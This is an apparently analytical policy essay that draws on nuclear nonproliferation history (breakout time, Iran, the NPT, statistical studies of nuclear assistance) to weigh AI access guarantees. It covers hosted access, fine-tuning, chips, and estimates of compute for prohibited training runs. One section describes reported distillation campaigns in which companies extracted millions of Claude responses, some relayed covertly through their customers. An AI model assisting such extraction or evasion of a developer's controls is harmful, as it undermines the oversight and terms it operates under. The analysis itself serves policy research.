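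The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the version of the scheme that the United States proposed to the United Nations. From 1953, under Atoms for Peace, the United States helped other countries acquire research reactors, including countries with no staff trained to run them. The countries owned the reactors, and inspectors checked their use. Wohlstetter observed that the planners of 1946 had thought this arrangement unworkable.

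India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States had supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. Both suppliers had told India that they did not regard any nuclear explosive as exclusively peaceful, but India had not accepted this interpretation and called its device peaceful. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not breach it. Afterward, the US government said that India had violated nothing except Canada's interpretation of its agreement with India. Wohlstetter accuses the US government of going to great lengths to hide the use of American heavy water.

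Wohlstetter's essay, published two years later, argued that treaty membership would not solve the problem. He expected that within about ten years many countries could be within hours of a bomb without having diverted any material. They could lawfully stockpile separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for research or as fuel while working on the other parts of a weapon. Safeguards could confirm that all the material was in place until the day the state decided to use it. Under the 1976 export rules, he wrote, a state that had promised not to make a bomb could get closer to one than the United States had been in the spring of 1947, when American bombs were in pieces and no trained team was ready to assemble them.

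He found the exporters inconsistent as well. The United States refused to license exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants, on the grounds that they would bring a buyer too close to a weapon. Yet between 1968 and 1976 it shipped 2,710 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 349 kilograms of separated plutonium to West Germany, which brought that country closer to a bomb than the plants would have.

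The essay has held up well as a description of the rules. Robichaud makes much the same point about the present system, under which a state can comply fully and still be "a screw's turn" away from a weapon. Wohlstetter's fear that this would also make countries want the bomb more has less support. A year after India's test, the CIA listed ten other countries that might follow. Robichaud counts only three that have acquired nuclear weapons since then (Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea), and South Africa later dismantled its six. Wohlstetter himself noted that earlier forecasts failed because they assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so.

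### Iran

In 2013, Iran had more than 10,000 centrifuges running and about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, nearly enough for one bomb if enriched further. Analysts put its breakout time at two to three months, as does the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. An interim agreement that year stopped enrichment to 20 percent. In 2015, Iran reached a full deal with six major powers and the European Union that relaxed sanctions in return for limits of 5,060 working centrifuges, 3.67 percent enrichment and a stock of 300 kilograms. These limits raised the breakout time to about a year for the first decade.

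President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By June 2020, estimates of the breakout time had fallen to three to six months. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* records that Iran started enriching to 60 percent in April 2021. An American official said in March 2022 that the breakout time might be as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it was "probably less than one week".

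State Department officials expected that a return to the 2015 limits would not fully restore Iran's one-year breakout time, according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran could have shipped out its uranium and dismantled its new centrifuges, but its engineers would still have known how to run more efficient machines.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared sites, about which Iran had failed to co-operate fully since 2019, according to *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), an IAEA report reproduced by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Iran had declared its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and inspectors were visiting its nuclear facilities almost daily. That stock broke the limits of the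 2015 deal, but the NPT sets no such limits. The enrichment that brought Iran closest to a bomb was therefore not what put it in breach of its safeguards agreement, much as Wohlstetter would have expected.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. According to anonymous officials cited in Ynet's *Despite War, Iran Could Still Build Nuclear Weapon Within a Year*, American intelligence had thought before the attacks that Iran could produce a finished weapon in three to six months, and afterwards extended the estimate to between nine months and a year. The estimate was the same in May 2026, after two months of a second war. This is less surprising because a state that still has uranium enriched to 60 percent needs few centrifuges to bring it to weapons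 grade.

The attacks also ended most outside observation. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending co-operation in July. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran declared them void in November. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Urges Iran to Take 'Steps' Towards Inspections* reports. Inspectors were able to visit only Bushehr that month.

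By November 2026, the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, or of more than eight tonnes enriched to lower levels (The Business Times, *Iran Extends Shutout of Nuclear Work With US War Deadlocked*). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, reported that he could not rule out diversion, though this is not evidence that Iran diverted any material. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West Presses Iran at IAEA to Let Inspections Resume*, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran Says UN Watchdog Cannot Demand Inspections Without Condemning Strikes*, 2026).

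### Japan

Japan has had nuclear material usable in weapons for much longer than Iran has. From 1968 to 1976, the United States exported 697 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 104 kilograms of separated plutonium to Japan for research. France sold Japan a reprocessing plant, and the United States did not object. Japan has since enriched uranium at home and accumulated tens of tonnes of separated plutonium, though most of it is stored in Britain and France. It has no nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects its facilities.

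A secret US study in 1963 named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually did, but Japan, West Germany, Sweden and Australia did not, although all four had the necessary industry or could have built it. Robichaud attributes such restraint partly to American security guarantees, which allies would have risked by building their own weapons, and partly to a growing norm against having them.

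Suppliers have tolerated nuclear activities in Japan that they would not accept elsewhere. Wohlstetter reports that South Korea complained about this in the 1970s, when the United States opposed a French sale of a reprocessing plant to Seoul. South Korea was also allied with the United States, which weakens the argument that Japan's treatment was justified because it was a trusted ally. A rule that depends on trust is also hard to write into a treaty that promises equal rights.

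### Capability, intention and violation

Breakout time measures only a state's capability, not its intention or whether it has broken a rule. The US intelligence community concluded in 2007 that Iran was technically able to build a bomb but had not decided to. In 2025 it publicly assessed that Iran was still not building one, even though the breakout time had fallen to days. India had both the capability and the intention in 1974, but whether it had violated its agreements was disputed. Japan has the capability but shows no sign of intending to build a bomb or of having broken a rule.

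Inspectors can measure uranium and count centrifuges, but they cannot determine whether a government has decided to build a bomb. Intentions can also change much faster than a country can build or dismantle an enrichment plant. The 2025 assessment relied partly on Iran's supreme leader not having restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. By April 2026 he was no longer in office, but the enriched uranium was, as far as anyone knew, still in the country.

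Some scholars, including the political scientist Tristan Volpe in *Leveraging Latency* (2023), think that latency gives a state bargaining power even if it never builds a weapon. A state with an enrichment plant can threaten to move closer to a bomb and offer to stop in return for concessions. For this to work, other governments have to believe both the threat and the offer. A state with only a small laboratory is too far from a bomb to make a believable threat, while other governments may not trust a promise to stop from a state that is only a few days away.

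Iran's experience is consistent with this argument, though one country cannot prove it. In 2015, when its breakout time was two to three months, Iran obtained relief from sanctions. After 2019 it sought relief again, notifying the IAEA before each breach of the deal and promising to reverse the steps if the sanctions ended. At the time, the Arms Control Association saw the breaches as pressure for sanctions relief rather than a rush to build a bomb. The relief did not come, and Iran kept enriching until its breakout time was about a week. Israel and the United States then attacked. Other things had changed since 2015, including the governments in Washington and Tehran, so the shorter breakout time may not have been decisive.

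The Arms Control Association also warned in 2020 that a fixation on breakout could be used to justify military strikes, which might persuade Iran to build a weapon as a deterrent. Holdren thinks Iran's incentive to do so is surely greater now than before the 2026 war.

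## Whether nuclear assistance spread weapons or won members

Iran, India and Japan are well-known cases because civilian technology brought each of them to a bomb or close to one, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing all countries, year by year, to see whether those that received civilian help were more likely to begin a weapons programme. Their results concern the risk in the Article IV exchange, not whether the offer of help persuaded any country to join the NPT. The evidence on that is mostly historical.

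### Studies that found a link

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one government offered another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He found that countries receiving this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to end up with a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. He found the same even for help that suppliers had thought innocuous, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

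The argument is that a country with trained staff and working laboratories can build a bomb more cheaply, so a smaller threat may be enough to make its government try. Miller (2017) disputes the conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, but describes two other ways civilian help might encourage proliferation. A nuclear establishment may lobby for a weapon to increase its own budget and prestige, and a civilian programme gives a government an excuse to buy equipment it wants for a bomb.

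Other researchers found a link between nuclear weapons and narrower kinds of help. In his 2010 book *Exporting the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig found that what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs, made nuclear weapons more likely. This is the least surprising of these results, since a government that accepts a bomb design presumably already wants nuclear weapons. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which earlier work had ignored although it is the most widely available source of help. They found a link with aid for the nuclear fuel cycle. The programme also pays for cancer treatment and pest control, and their result gives no reason to worry about that aid.

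A country's latent capacity to build a bomb seems to matter as well. In 2007, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke scored countries on seven assets useful for a bomb, including uranium deposits, metallurgists, nuclear engineers and electricity production. Countries with higher scores were more likely to seek or get nuclear weapons. But most of these assets come with industrialization, so the score is little help in judging what foreign assistance added.

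Fuhrmann's article drew replies from four critics, which the same journal published with his response (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*). Fuhrmann's research gives suppliers reason to hesitate even over a training course. Research by Kroenig, one of the critics, supports a less sweeping policy, under which suppliers would refuse to sell enrichment plants but could still sell reactors.

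Hymans (2011) took the opposite view from Fuhrmann, arguing from the case of Yugoslavia that civil nuclear cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's capacity to build weapons. Yugoslavia considered building a bomb but never made a serious attempt. A single case can show that assistance does not always add to weapons capacity, but not how often it fails to.

### Reactors and the decision to seek a bomb

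Fuhrmann's measure of assistance is very broad. Miller points out that more than 20 countries in the data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Fuhrmann separated the agreements by type in his 2012 book *Atomic Assistance* and still found that nuclear energy agreements were associated with a higher likelihood of pursuing weapons. But an agreement may still count as assistance even if the supplier delivered very little.

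Miller therefore counted power reactors instead of agreements. He left out research reactors, which many countries own without producing nuclear electricity. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, his data record whether the country began to pursue nuclear weapons in the following year. Pursuit means an important step such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology used only for weapons. The rates are Miller's, and the numbers of programmes are calculated from them.

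| Country's position | Observations | Weapons programmes started | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with a working reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than countries without one. But countries with a reactor either working or under construction started them more than twice as often as countries with neither. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if reactors made no difference.

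These comparisons ignore other differences between countries. Those with reactors tend to be richer and more industrial, which would help them build a bomb, but they may also have nuclear-armed allies and so less need for one. Miller ran nine statistical models to account for these differences, using three measures of an energy programme and three sets of controls. Energy programmes went with a lower chance of pursuing weapons in seven of the models, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine. He did not control for cooperation agreements or NPT membership, because an energy programme might make a country more likely to pursue weapons through them, and controlling for them could have hidden that effect.

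Among the results that account for wealth and industry, the least favourable to Miller's argument is that a country with a reactor operating or under construction has 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. For a country at the average yearly risk in the data, about 0.24 percent, that would raise its chance of starting one over 30 years from about 7 percent to about 10 percent. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by seven in the same model.

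The main weakness is that only fifteen weapons programmes began in the whole period, at most four of them in countries that already had a reactor or were building one. Removing Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons work began, cuts the estimated odds ratio in the simplest model from 2.7 to 2.1. Miller admits that his tests have limited statistical power, but replies that the conventional view implies a large effect and most of his estimates are small and negative. This is a good argument against the view that reactors usually lead to bombs, but it does not rule out a moderate effect, which would still be serious.

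Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a power reactor operating or under construction and never pursued a nuclear weapon. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before it started a weapons programme, and historians dispute whether it wanted a bomb.

Among countries that had already begun to pursue weapons, those with an energy programme were not clearly more likely to succeed either. Since 1954, four of the nine with an energy programme got the bomb, as did three of the eight without one. This comparison is even more fragile, because North Korea is hard to classify. If it counts as having had an energy programme, the shares become 50 percent and 29 percent. With other scholars' lists of weapons programmes, the advantage of having an energy programme mostly disappears or reverses.

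All these studies count weapons programmes or weapons, so they miss states that stop just short, which a state may do on purpose. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter on how countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear programmes, describes latency as a possible path to greater security, but one with many obstacles. If assistance brought a country close to a bomb and it stayed there, as Japan has, the statistics would show no harm.

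### How dependence can restrain a recipient

Miller agrees that energy programmes make it technically easier to build a bomb. But he thinks two political effects offset this, both caused largely by governments that feared the spread of weapons.

The first is that outsiders watch civilian programmes closely. Reactors are easy to see, foreign companies visit them, and they usually come with inspections. Miller compared 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of the assessments of countries with energy programmes, and in 52 percent of the others. But assessments of countries with energy programmes were hardly more accurate overall, because 48 percent of them overestimated the weapons programme, compared with 15 percent of the others. Miller notes that declassified documents may be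 a biased sample.

Analysts could miss weapons work in a country without an energy programme, as they largely did in Iraq. In 1983, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and judged that a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War of 1990–91 interrupted its work.

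The other effect is that a country that depends on foreign fuel has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and all but one of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Countries with energy programmes also faced American nonproliferation sanctions more often, in 29 percent of the years they were pursuing weapons, compared with 9 percent for countries without such programmes.

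Taiwan and South Korea began building power reactors in the 1970s, shortly after starting weapons programmes. In 1977, Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands about their nuclear work. Most thought Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors from South Korea unless it gave up plans for a reprocessing plant. Both governments ended their weapons programmes later in the decade. They also feared losing American protection and aid, so nobody can say how much the threat to their nuclear supplies influenced these decisions.

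Sweden's planners had wanted the civilian programme to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product, but its dependence on American supplies made a bomb harder to build. By the early 1960s, Swedish reactors relied on American heavy water, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with the United States. The cheaper alternative was a reactor that ran on American enriched uranium, under American inspection.

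This kind of restraint did not stop France, South Africa, India or Pakistan, which all got the bomb while they had nuclear energy programmes. France chose a reactor design that made plutonium without foreign supplies, and the United States did not threaten it with sanctions. South African leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they gave up their weapons programme. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when other interests came first.

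The restraint may also be weakening. A Belfer Center policy brief based on Miller's article warns that the United States loses leverage as its nuclear industry shrinks. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World*, a 2020 report with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicted that sanctions would become less effective as countries found ways around them and American financial dominance declined.

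### Who asks for help, and who gets it

All these estimates are hard to interpret because nuclear assistance was not given at random. A government that has already decided to build a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help, which provides both technology and an excuse for nuclear work. Sweden's early plans fit this pattern. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after their weapons programmes had started. If governments like these also sign many cooperation agreements, the agreements will predict weapons programmes without causing them, and Fuhrmann's method will overstate the danger of assistance.

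Miller compares one year's reactors with the next year's decisions, but this helps only a little, because a government can want a bomb for many years before it takes a step that a historian would count as pursuit.

Suppliers also choose whom to help. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that they favoured allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies themselves, other democracies. He found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided them. This selection could bias the results either way. Many allies had American or Soviet protection and so less need for a bomb. The enemy of a supplier's enemy had a dangerous rival, and might have wanted a bomb even without help.

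The same problem affects the finding about the IAEA. Getmansky, in *Who Gets What from IOs*, shows that the agency's help with agriculture and health is more likely to go to poorer members, while its help with the fuel cycle goes to relatively wealthy ones. The recipients of fuel-cycle aid may therefore have been better able to build a bomb even before they received it.

Fuhrmann's result that nuclear assistance is most dangerous in threatened states can be read in two ways. Assistance may tempt a government that feels insecure, or insecurity may lead it to seek both the assistance and the weapon. The case that help with enrichment and reprocessing adds to the danger is still fairly strong, because the recipient has less to do on its own to make bomb material. The case that ordinary reactors add to the danger is weak, and the question is unsettled for training and research.

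### Why states joined the NPT

Judging by who joined, Article IV did little to win over the states that mattered most. France and China stayed out at first, as did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Carl Robichaud, in Asterisk, compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence", more a signal than a barrier. Membership rose from 46 countries to 91 by 1975, but the offer of peaceful technology largely failed to sway the countries most interested in a weapon.

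For the NPT's first two decades, a state could refuse to join and lose little, because it could get much of the same peaceful nuclear assistance anyway. Any member of the IAEA may apply for technical cooperation, and a country can belong to the agency without joining the NPT. Until 1978, the United States would sell nuclear goods to a country that kept some of its other facilities closed to inspectors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not require inspection of all a buyer's facilities until 1992. Donors did give extra money to IAEA projects in NPT countries as a reward for membership, according to Goodman, but this added to benefits that countries outside the treaty could also receive.

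Robichaud's main reasons why so few countries built the bomb include American and Soviet security guarantees, the norm against nuclear weapons, controls on nuclear trade, and the threat of sanctions or force. Peaceful technology is not among them. The norm gave neighbours a way to avoid an arms race that none of them wanted, because they could reassure one another by joining the NPT and a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the treaty creating the first such zone.

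Article IV may have done more to increase the treaty's membership than to stop countries from building nuclear weapons. Most countries were never going to build a bomb, so they gave up little by joining, and even a modest benefit could have persuaded them to join. But persuading them added very little restraint, which is probably the largest difficulty in crediting Article IV with the treaty's success. The near-universal membership did strengthen the norm against building nuclear weapons, though, and may have influenced the few countries that were undecided.

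The clearest attempts to trade assistance for restraint were separate deals. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in return for economic and security assistance. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, the year the Soviet Union agreed to help it build a power reactor. The timing suggests a trade, but construction never began, and North Korea was already working in secret on a reactor for making plutonium. In 1994, it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors. An international consortium started work on them only in 2002, stopped a year later and never delivered them. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. It had less reason to keep its promise without the reactors, though a government so set on a weapon might have broken it anyway.

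Supplies of fuel and reactors seem to have been better at keeping states from building weapons than at bringing them into the treaty. Taiwan and South Korea backed down because particular suppliers could withhold them. A general promise of exchange would not have given those suppliers this leverage.

The superpowers supported all of this by negotiating the treaty together and restraining their own allies. The Quincy Institute argues that such co-operation drove nonproliferation for decades and has faltered in recent years. If so, the next decade may show how well the treaty's benefits alone can keep members in.

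### What the members received

According to Goodman, the IAEA's yearly assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, about 50 percent more than the world economy grew. The money has paid for radiation therapy in poorer countries and for sterilising insects that spread sleeping sickness, among many other projects.

Individual countries received small amounts of assistance. Getmansky analysed the national projects that the agency funded between 2004 and 2012. The median country received about $347,000 a year in 2009 dollars, and nearly 30 percent of the yearly allocations were zero or very small. Total funding fell from $49 million in 2004 to $45 million in 2012, while the number of recipients rose from 104 to 119, so the average recipient's share fell by about a fifth, though it had been higher in 2010. These sums exclude regional projects, but even the largest national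 allocations were only about $2 million a year, while a single power reactor costs billions.

Donors can give less because contributions to the main fund are voluntary. The United States provided a quarter of the money in those years, followed by Japan with 16 percent. A country that fails to pay its expected share is likely to receive less.

Developing countries regard the money as development aid, while richer donor countries see it as something they give in exchange for developing countries letting the agency concentrate on inspections and safety. A budget that donors consider generous for avoiding conflict within the agency can therefore look meagre to a government that expected help with its development. More aid would not resolve the separate complaints about export controls.

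Getmansky also found that politics affects who gets help. Countries whose policies differ from those of the United States became more likely to receive aid, and in some cases received more of it, when they joined the IAEA's board or accepted the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement. Neither step made a difference for countries already close to the United States. This looks like a reward for co-operation. But the data cover only what the agency funded, so some of the pattern could arise because countries applied more often after taking these steps.

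No formal rule links IAEA technical cooperation to good behaviour, but Iran learned that the two are linked in practice. In 2006, the IAEA refused Iran's request for safety help with a research reactor because of proliferation concerns. After Iran agreed in 2015 to apply the Additional Protocol, it asked for assistance again. The technical cooperation programme may thus have been more useful for getting existing members to accept stricter inspections than for attracting new members.

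### What could carry over to AI

Of the lessons from nuclear assistance, the distinction between kinds of help should apply best to AI. The nuclear studies give the strongest grounds for concern about technology that lets a recipient make its own bomb material, and the weakest about services and equipment that leave it reliant on others. An access guarantee could similarly separate using a frontier model from being able to build one. But Fuhrmann's finding about training suggests that teaching skills may help recipients build models, and technical help for AI would consist largely of such teaching.

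The nuclear record is a weaker guide to recipients' motives. Most countries had little use for a nuclear weapon, so they gave up little by forgoing one, and this probably kept the number of weapons programmes low whatever suppliers did. Frontier AI promises economic as well as military advantages, so far more states would have a reason to want it. Even if an AI agreement offered the same kind of help as the nuclear regime, many more recipients could try to develop frontier AI themselves.

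The supplier's power to stop a recipient depends on what it has supplied. A state that relies on hosted access is in a position like Taiwan's in 1977, except that a cut-off would take effect even sooner. A state that holds a model's weights is closer to France, which had chosen reactors that needed no foreign supplies. Either way, pressure works only if other suppliers are unwilling to step in. Some research that Miller reviews suggests that nuclear exporters lowered their standards when competing for customers, and AI companies in rival states would have the same incentive. The supplier's government must also be prepared to use its power. The United States was prepared to do so with Taiwan, but not with Pakistan once other interests intervened.

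## What each form of AI access lets a recipient do

An access guarantee could cover anything from a translation app to the method for training a frontier model. Experience with nuclear technology suggests that help with using a technology should be kept separate from help with making it. This separation is harder with AI, because a model's answers can be used to train another model, and the chips that run models can also train them.

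### Applications, hosted access and fine-tuning

A finished application is a program built for the general public, such as a chat assistant, or for a particular job, such as reading chest scans. The recipient needs only a device, an internet connection and the subscription fee, but many people lack these. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. In early 2025, a year of ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries.

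If the supplier withdraws an application, the recipient keeps the work it has already done with it, and its people are used to such tools. But the recipient is hardly any closer to frontier development. For example, a hospital can use a foreign program to read scans for five years and learn almost nothing about how to build one.

Hosted access usually runs through an application programming interface, or API, which lets local companies build products on the supplier's model, such as farming advice by text message. In early 2025, sending a million tokens to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost about $18. Dennis and colleagues calculated that this was 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia, though prices were falling quickly. If access ends, the products stop working unless their makers can switch to another model. But the recipient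 keeps the answers it saved and can train a model on them.

With hosted fine-tuning, the recipient sends examples and the supplier trains a version of its model on them. This could matter a great deal to countries whose languages the leading models handle badly, since developers have optimised most of those models for English. The supplier keeps the adapted weights, but the recipient still has its examples, which it could use to adapt a different model, and staff who have learned to choose examples and test the results. Those skills are a small part of what building a model requires. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a supplier would have to retest the model after each adaptation.

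### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Google researchers developed a form of it in 2015, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says distillation appeals to competitors mainly because it gives them training data that is otherwise expensive to collect. A developer can put questions to a stronger model and train its own model on the answers.

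The leading American companies forbid customers to do this to build a rival model. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China. They appear in its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in a June letter to two US senators described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

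| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
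| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so they should not be added. The later totals for Moonshot and DeepSeek probably include some exchanges that never became training data. Anthropic says both companies secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

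These are one company's claims about its competitors. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied similar American allegations in September and replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American developer Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among other models, to generate early training data.

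The Chinese companies' gains from distillation are harder to establish than the number of questions they asked. In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies that have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and claims that this made their development significantly faster and cheaper. Toner had told the Senate in April that the public evidence did not show how much distillation mattered, and that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies kept up.

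The agencies base their judgement largely on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is good evidence that the companies valued the data, but weaker evidence of how much their models improved. Anthropic has more direct evidence from its own research, in which distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, but it is also one of the few organisations able to run the experiment.

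For a rough estimate of the compute distillation takes, suppose each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges gave 1,000 tokens of usable text, which may be far too low for long programming sessions. The total would be about 1.5 × 10¹¹ tokens, or 1 percent of the 15 trillion in some of the largest known training sets. Training the illustrative model with 100 billion weights on that text would take about 9 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 6 × 10²⁴ to make the model. Distillation on this scale therefore takes relatively little compute to improve a model the recipient already has, but it cannot copy the stronger model wholesale, as Toner stresses. A state with no model of its own would have to train or download one.

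Anthropic argues that export controls limit large-scale distillation because it still takes advanced chips. On the figures above, 1,000 chips could do the training in under three days. But companies also use a stronger model to set and grade tasks for reinforcement learning, which can take far more computation. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that the controls do not cover unauthorised distillation itself.

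A state with a treaty right to hosted access would not need false accounts to distill a model, which means training its own model on the hosted model's answers. Its ministries would be legitimate customers with good reason to send millions of requests, so the treaty would have to prohibit distillation explicitly. Ending their access would stop new answers, but the state would keep the ones it had saved. Access would also have to end quickly to do much good. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A recipient always entitled to the newest model could keep updating its training data in the same way.

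A recipient can also use a hosted model to do AI research. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its systems for developing models and to study new model designs, that Zhipu used it to score and filter training data, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. The American agencies add that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool for its internal software. None of these accounts measures how much time the companies saved. The help consisted of ordinary programming and data work, which a ministry or bank would also want from a hosted model. A treaty could ban using hosted models for frontier research, but withholding the skills involved would make the models much less useful.

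### Capacity abroad

Dedicated inference capacity abroad is a block of chips that the supplier reserves for the recipient in another country's data centre. It lets a government plan services without competing with other customers for computing power. If access ends, the recipient keeps its software and saved outputs but can no longer use the machines.

The contract determines what else the recipient can do with the machines. Dennis and colleagues distinguish cloud services that offer ready-made tools from those that give direct virtual access to the hardware. With direct access, the recipient can run whatever it likes, including a training run, unless someone checks. Even if the recipient has promised to use the hardware only for inference, the equipment may also be able to train models. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines AI chips to include those used for either training or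 inference.

If the chips stay abroad, the supplier can still switch them off during a suspicious run, and the recipient could prevent this only by seizing a data center in another country. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed similar protection for enrichment plants in 1946, although it would have put an international authority in charge.

### Chips on the recipient's soil

If the chips are in the recipient's own country, the supplier can no longer switch them off unless it has built in a way to do so. The recipient can also choose what to run and protect sensitive data better. If supply stops, it keeps the chips, which go on working for years but fall behind newer ones.

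The time such a state would need for a prohibited training run is the AI counterpart of nuclear breakout time. A simple estimate is

T = C / (N × p × u)

where T is the length of the run in seconds, C is the computation it takes in FLOP, N is the number of chips, p is each chip's top speed in FLOP per second, and u is utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice.

At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take them 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

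| Computation | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 years | 145 days |

The first row is the limit in both draft treaties. The second is about half the computation used for GPT-4, by Belfield's figure, and the third is 25 times the GPT-4 amount. With 10,000 chips, a state could exceed a 10²⁴ limit between two weekly inspections, but a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would probably take too long to be worthwhile.

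A state might well need 10,000 chips for civilian purposes. At the same speed, those chips could generate about 20,000 answers a second from the illustrative model, at 1,000 tokens each, or around 35 answers a day for each person in a country of 50 million. The real number would be lower, and the country would need more chips, because chips usually run further below their top speed when generating text and an AI agent uses far more than 1,000 tokens on a long task. As with uranium enrichment, ordinary civilian use can require more capacity than the forbidden use.

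Better algorithms shorten T without new chips by reducing C, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If C kept falling threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, and the state could use the new methods, a run that would take four years if started now would take 16 months if started in one year, 161 days if started in two and 54 days if started in three. If the state waited 16 months and then trained for 11, it would finish in 27 months instead of 48.

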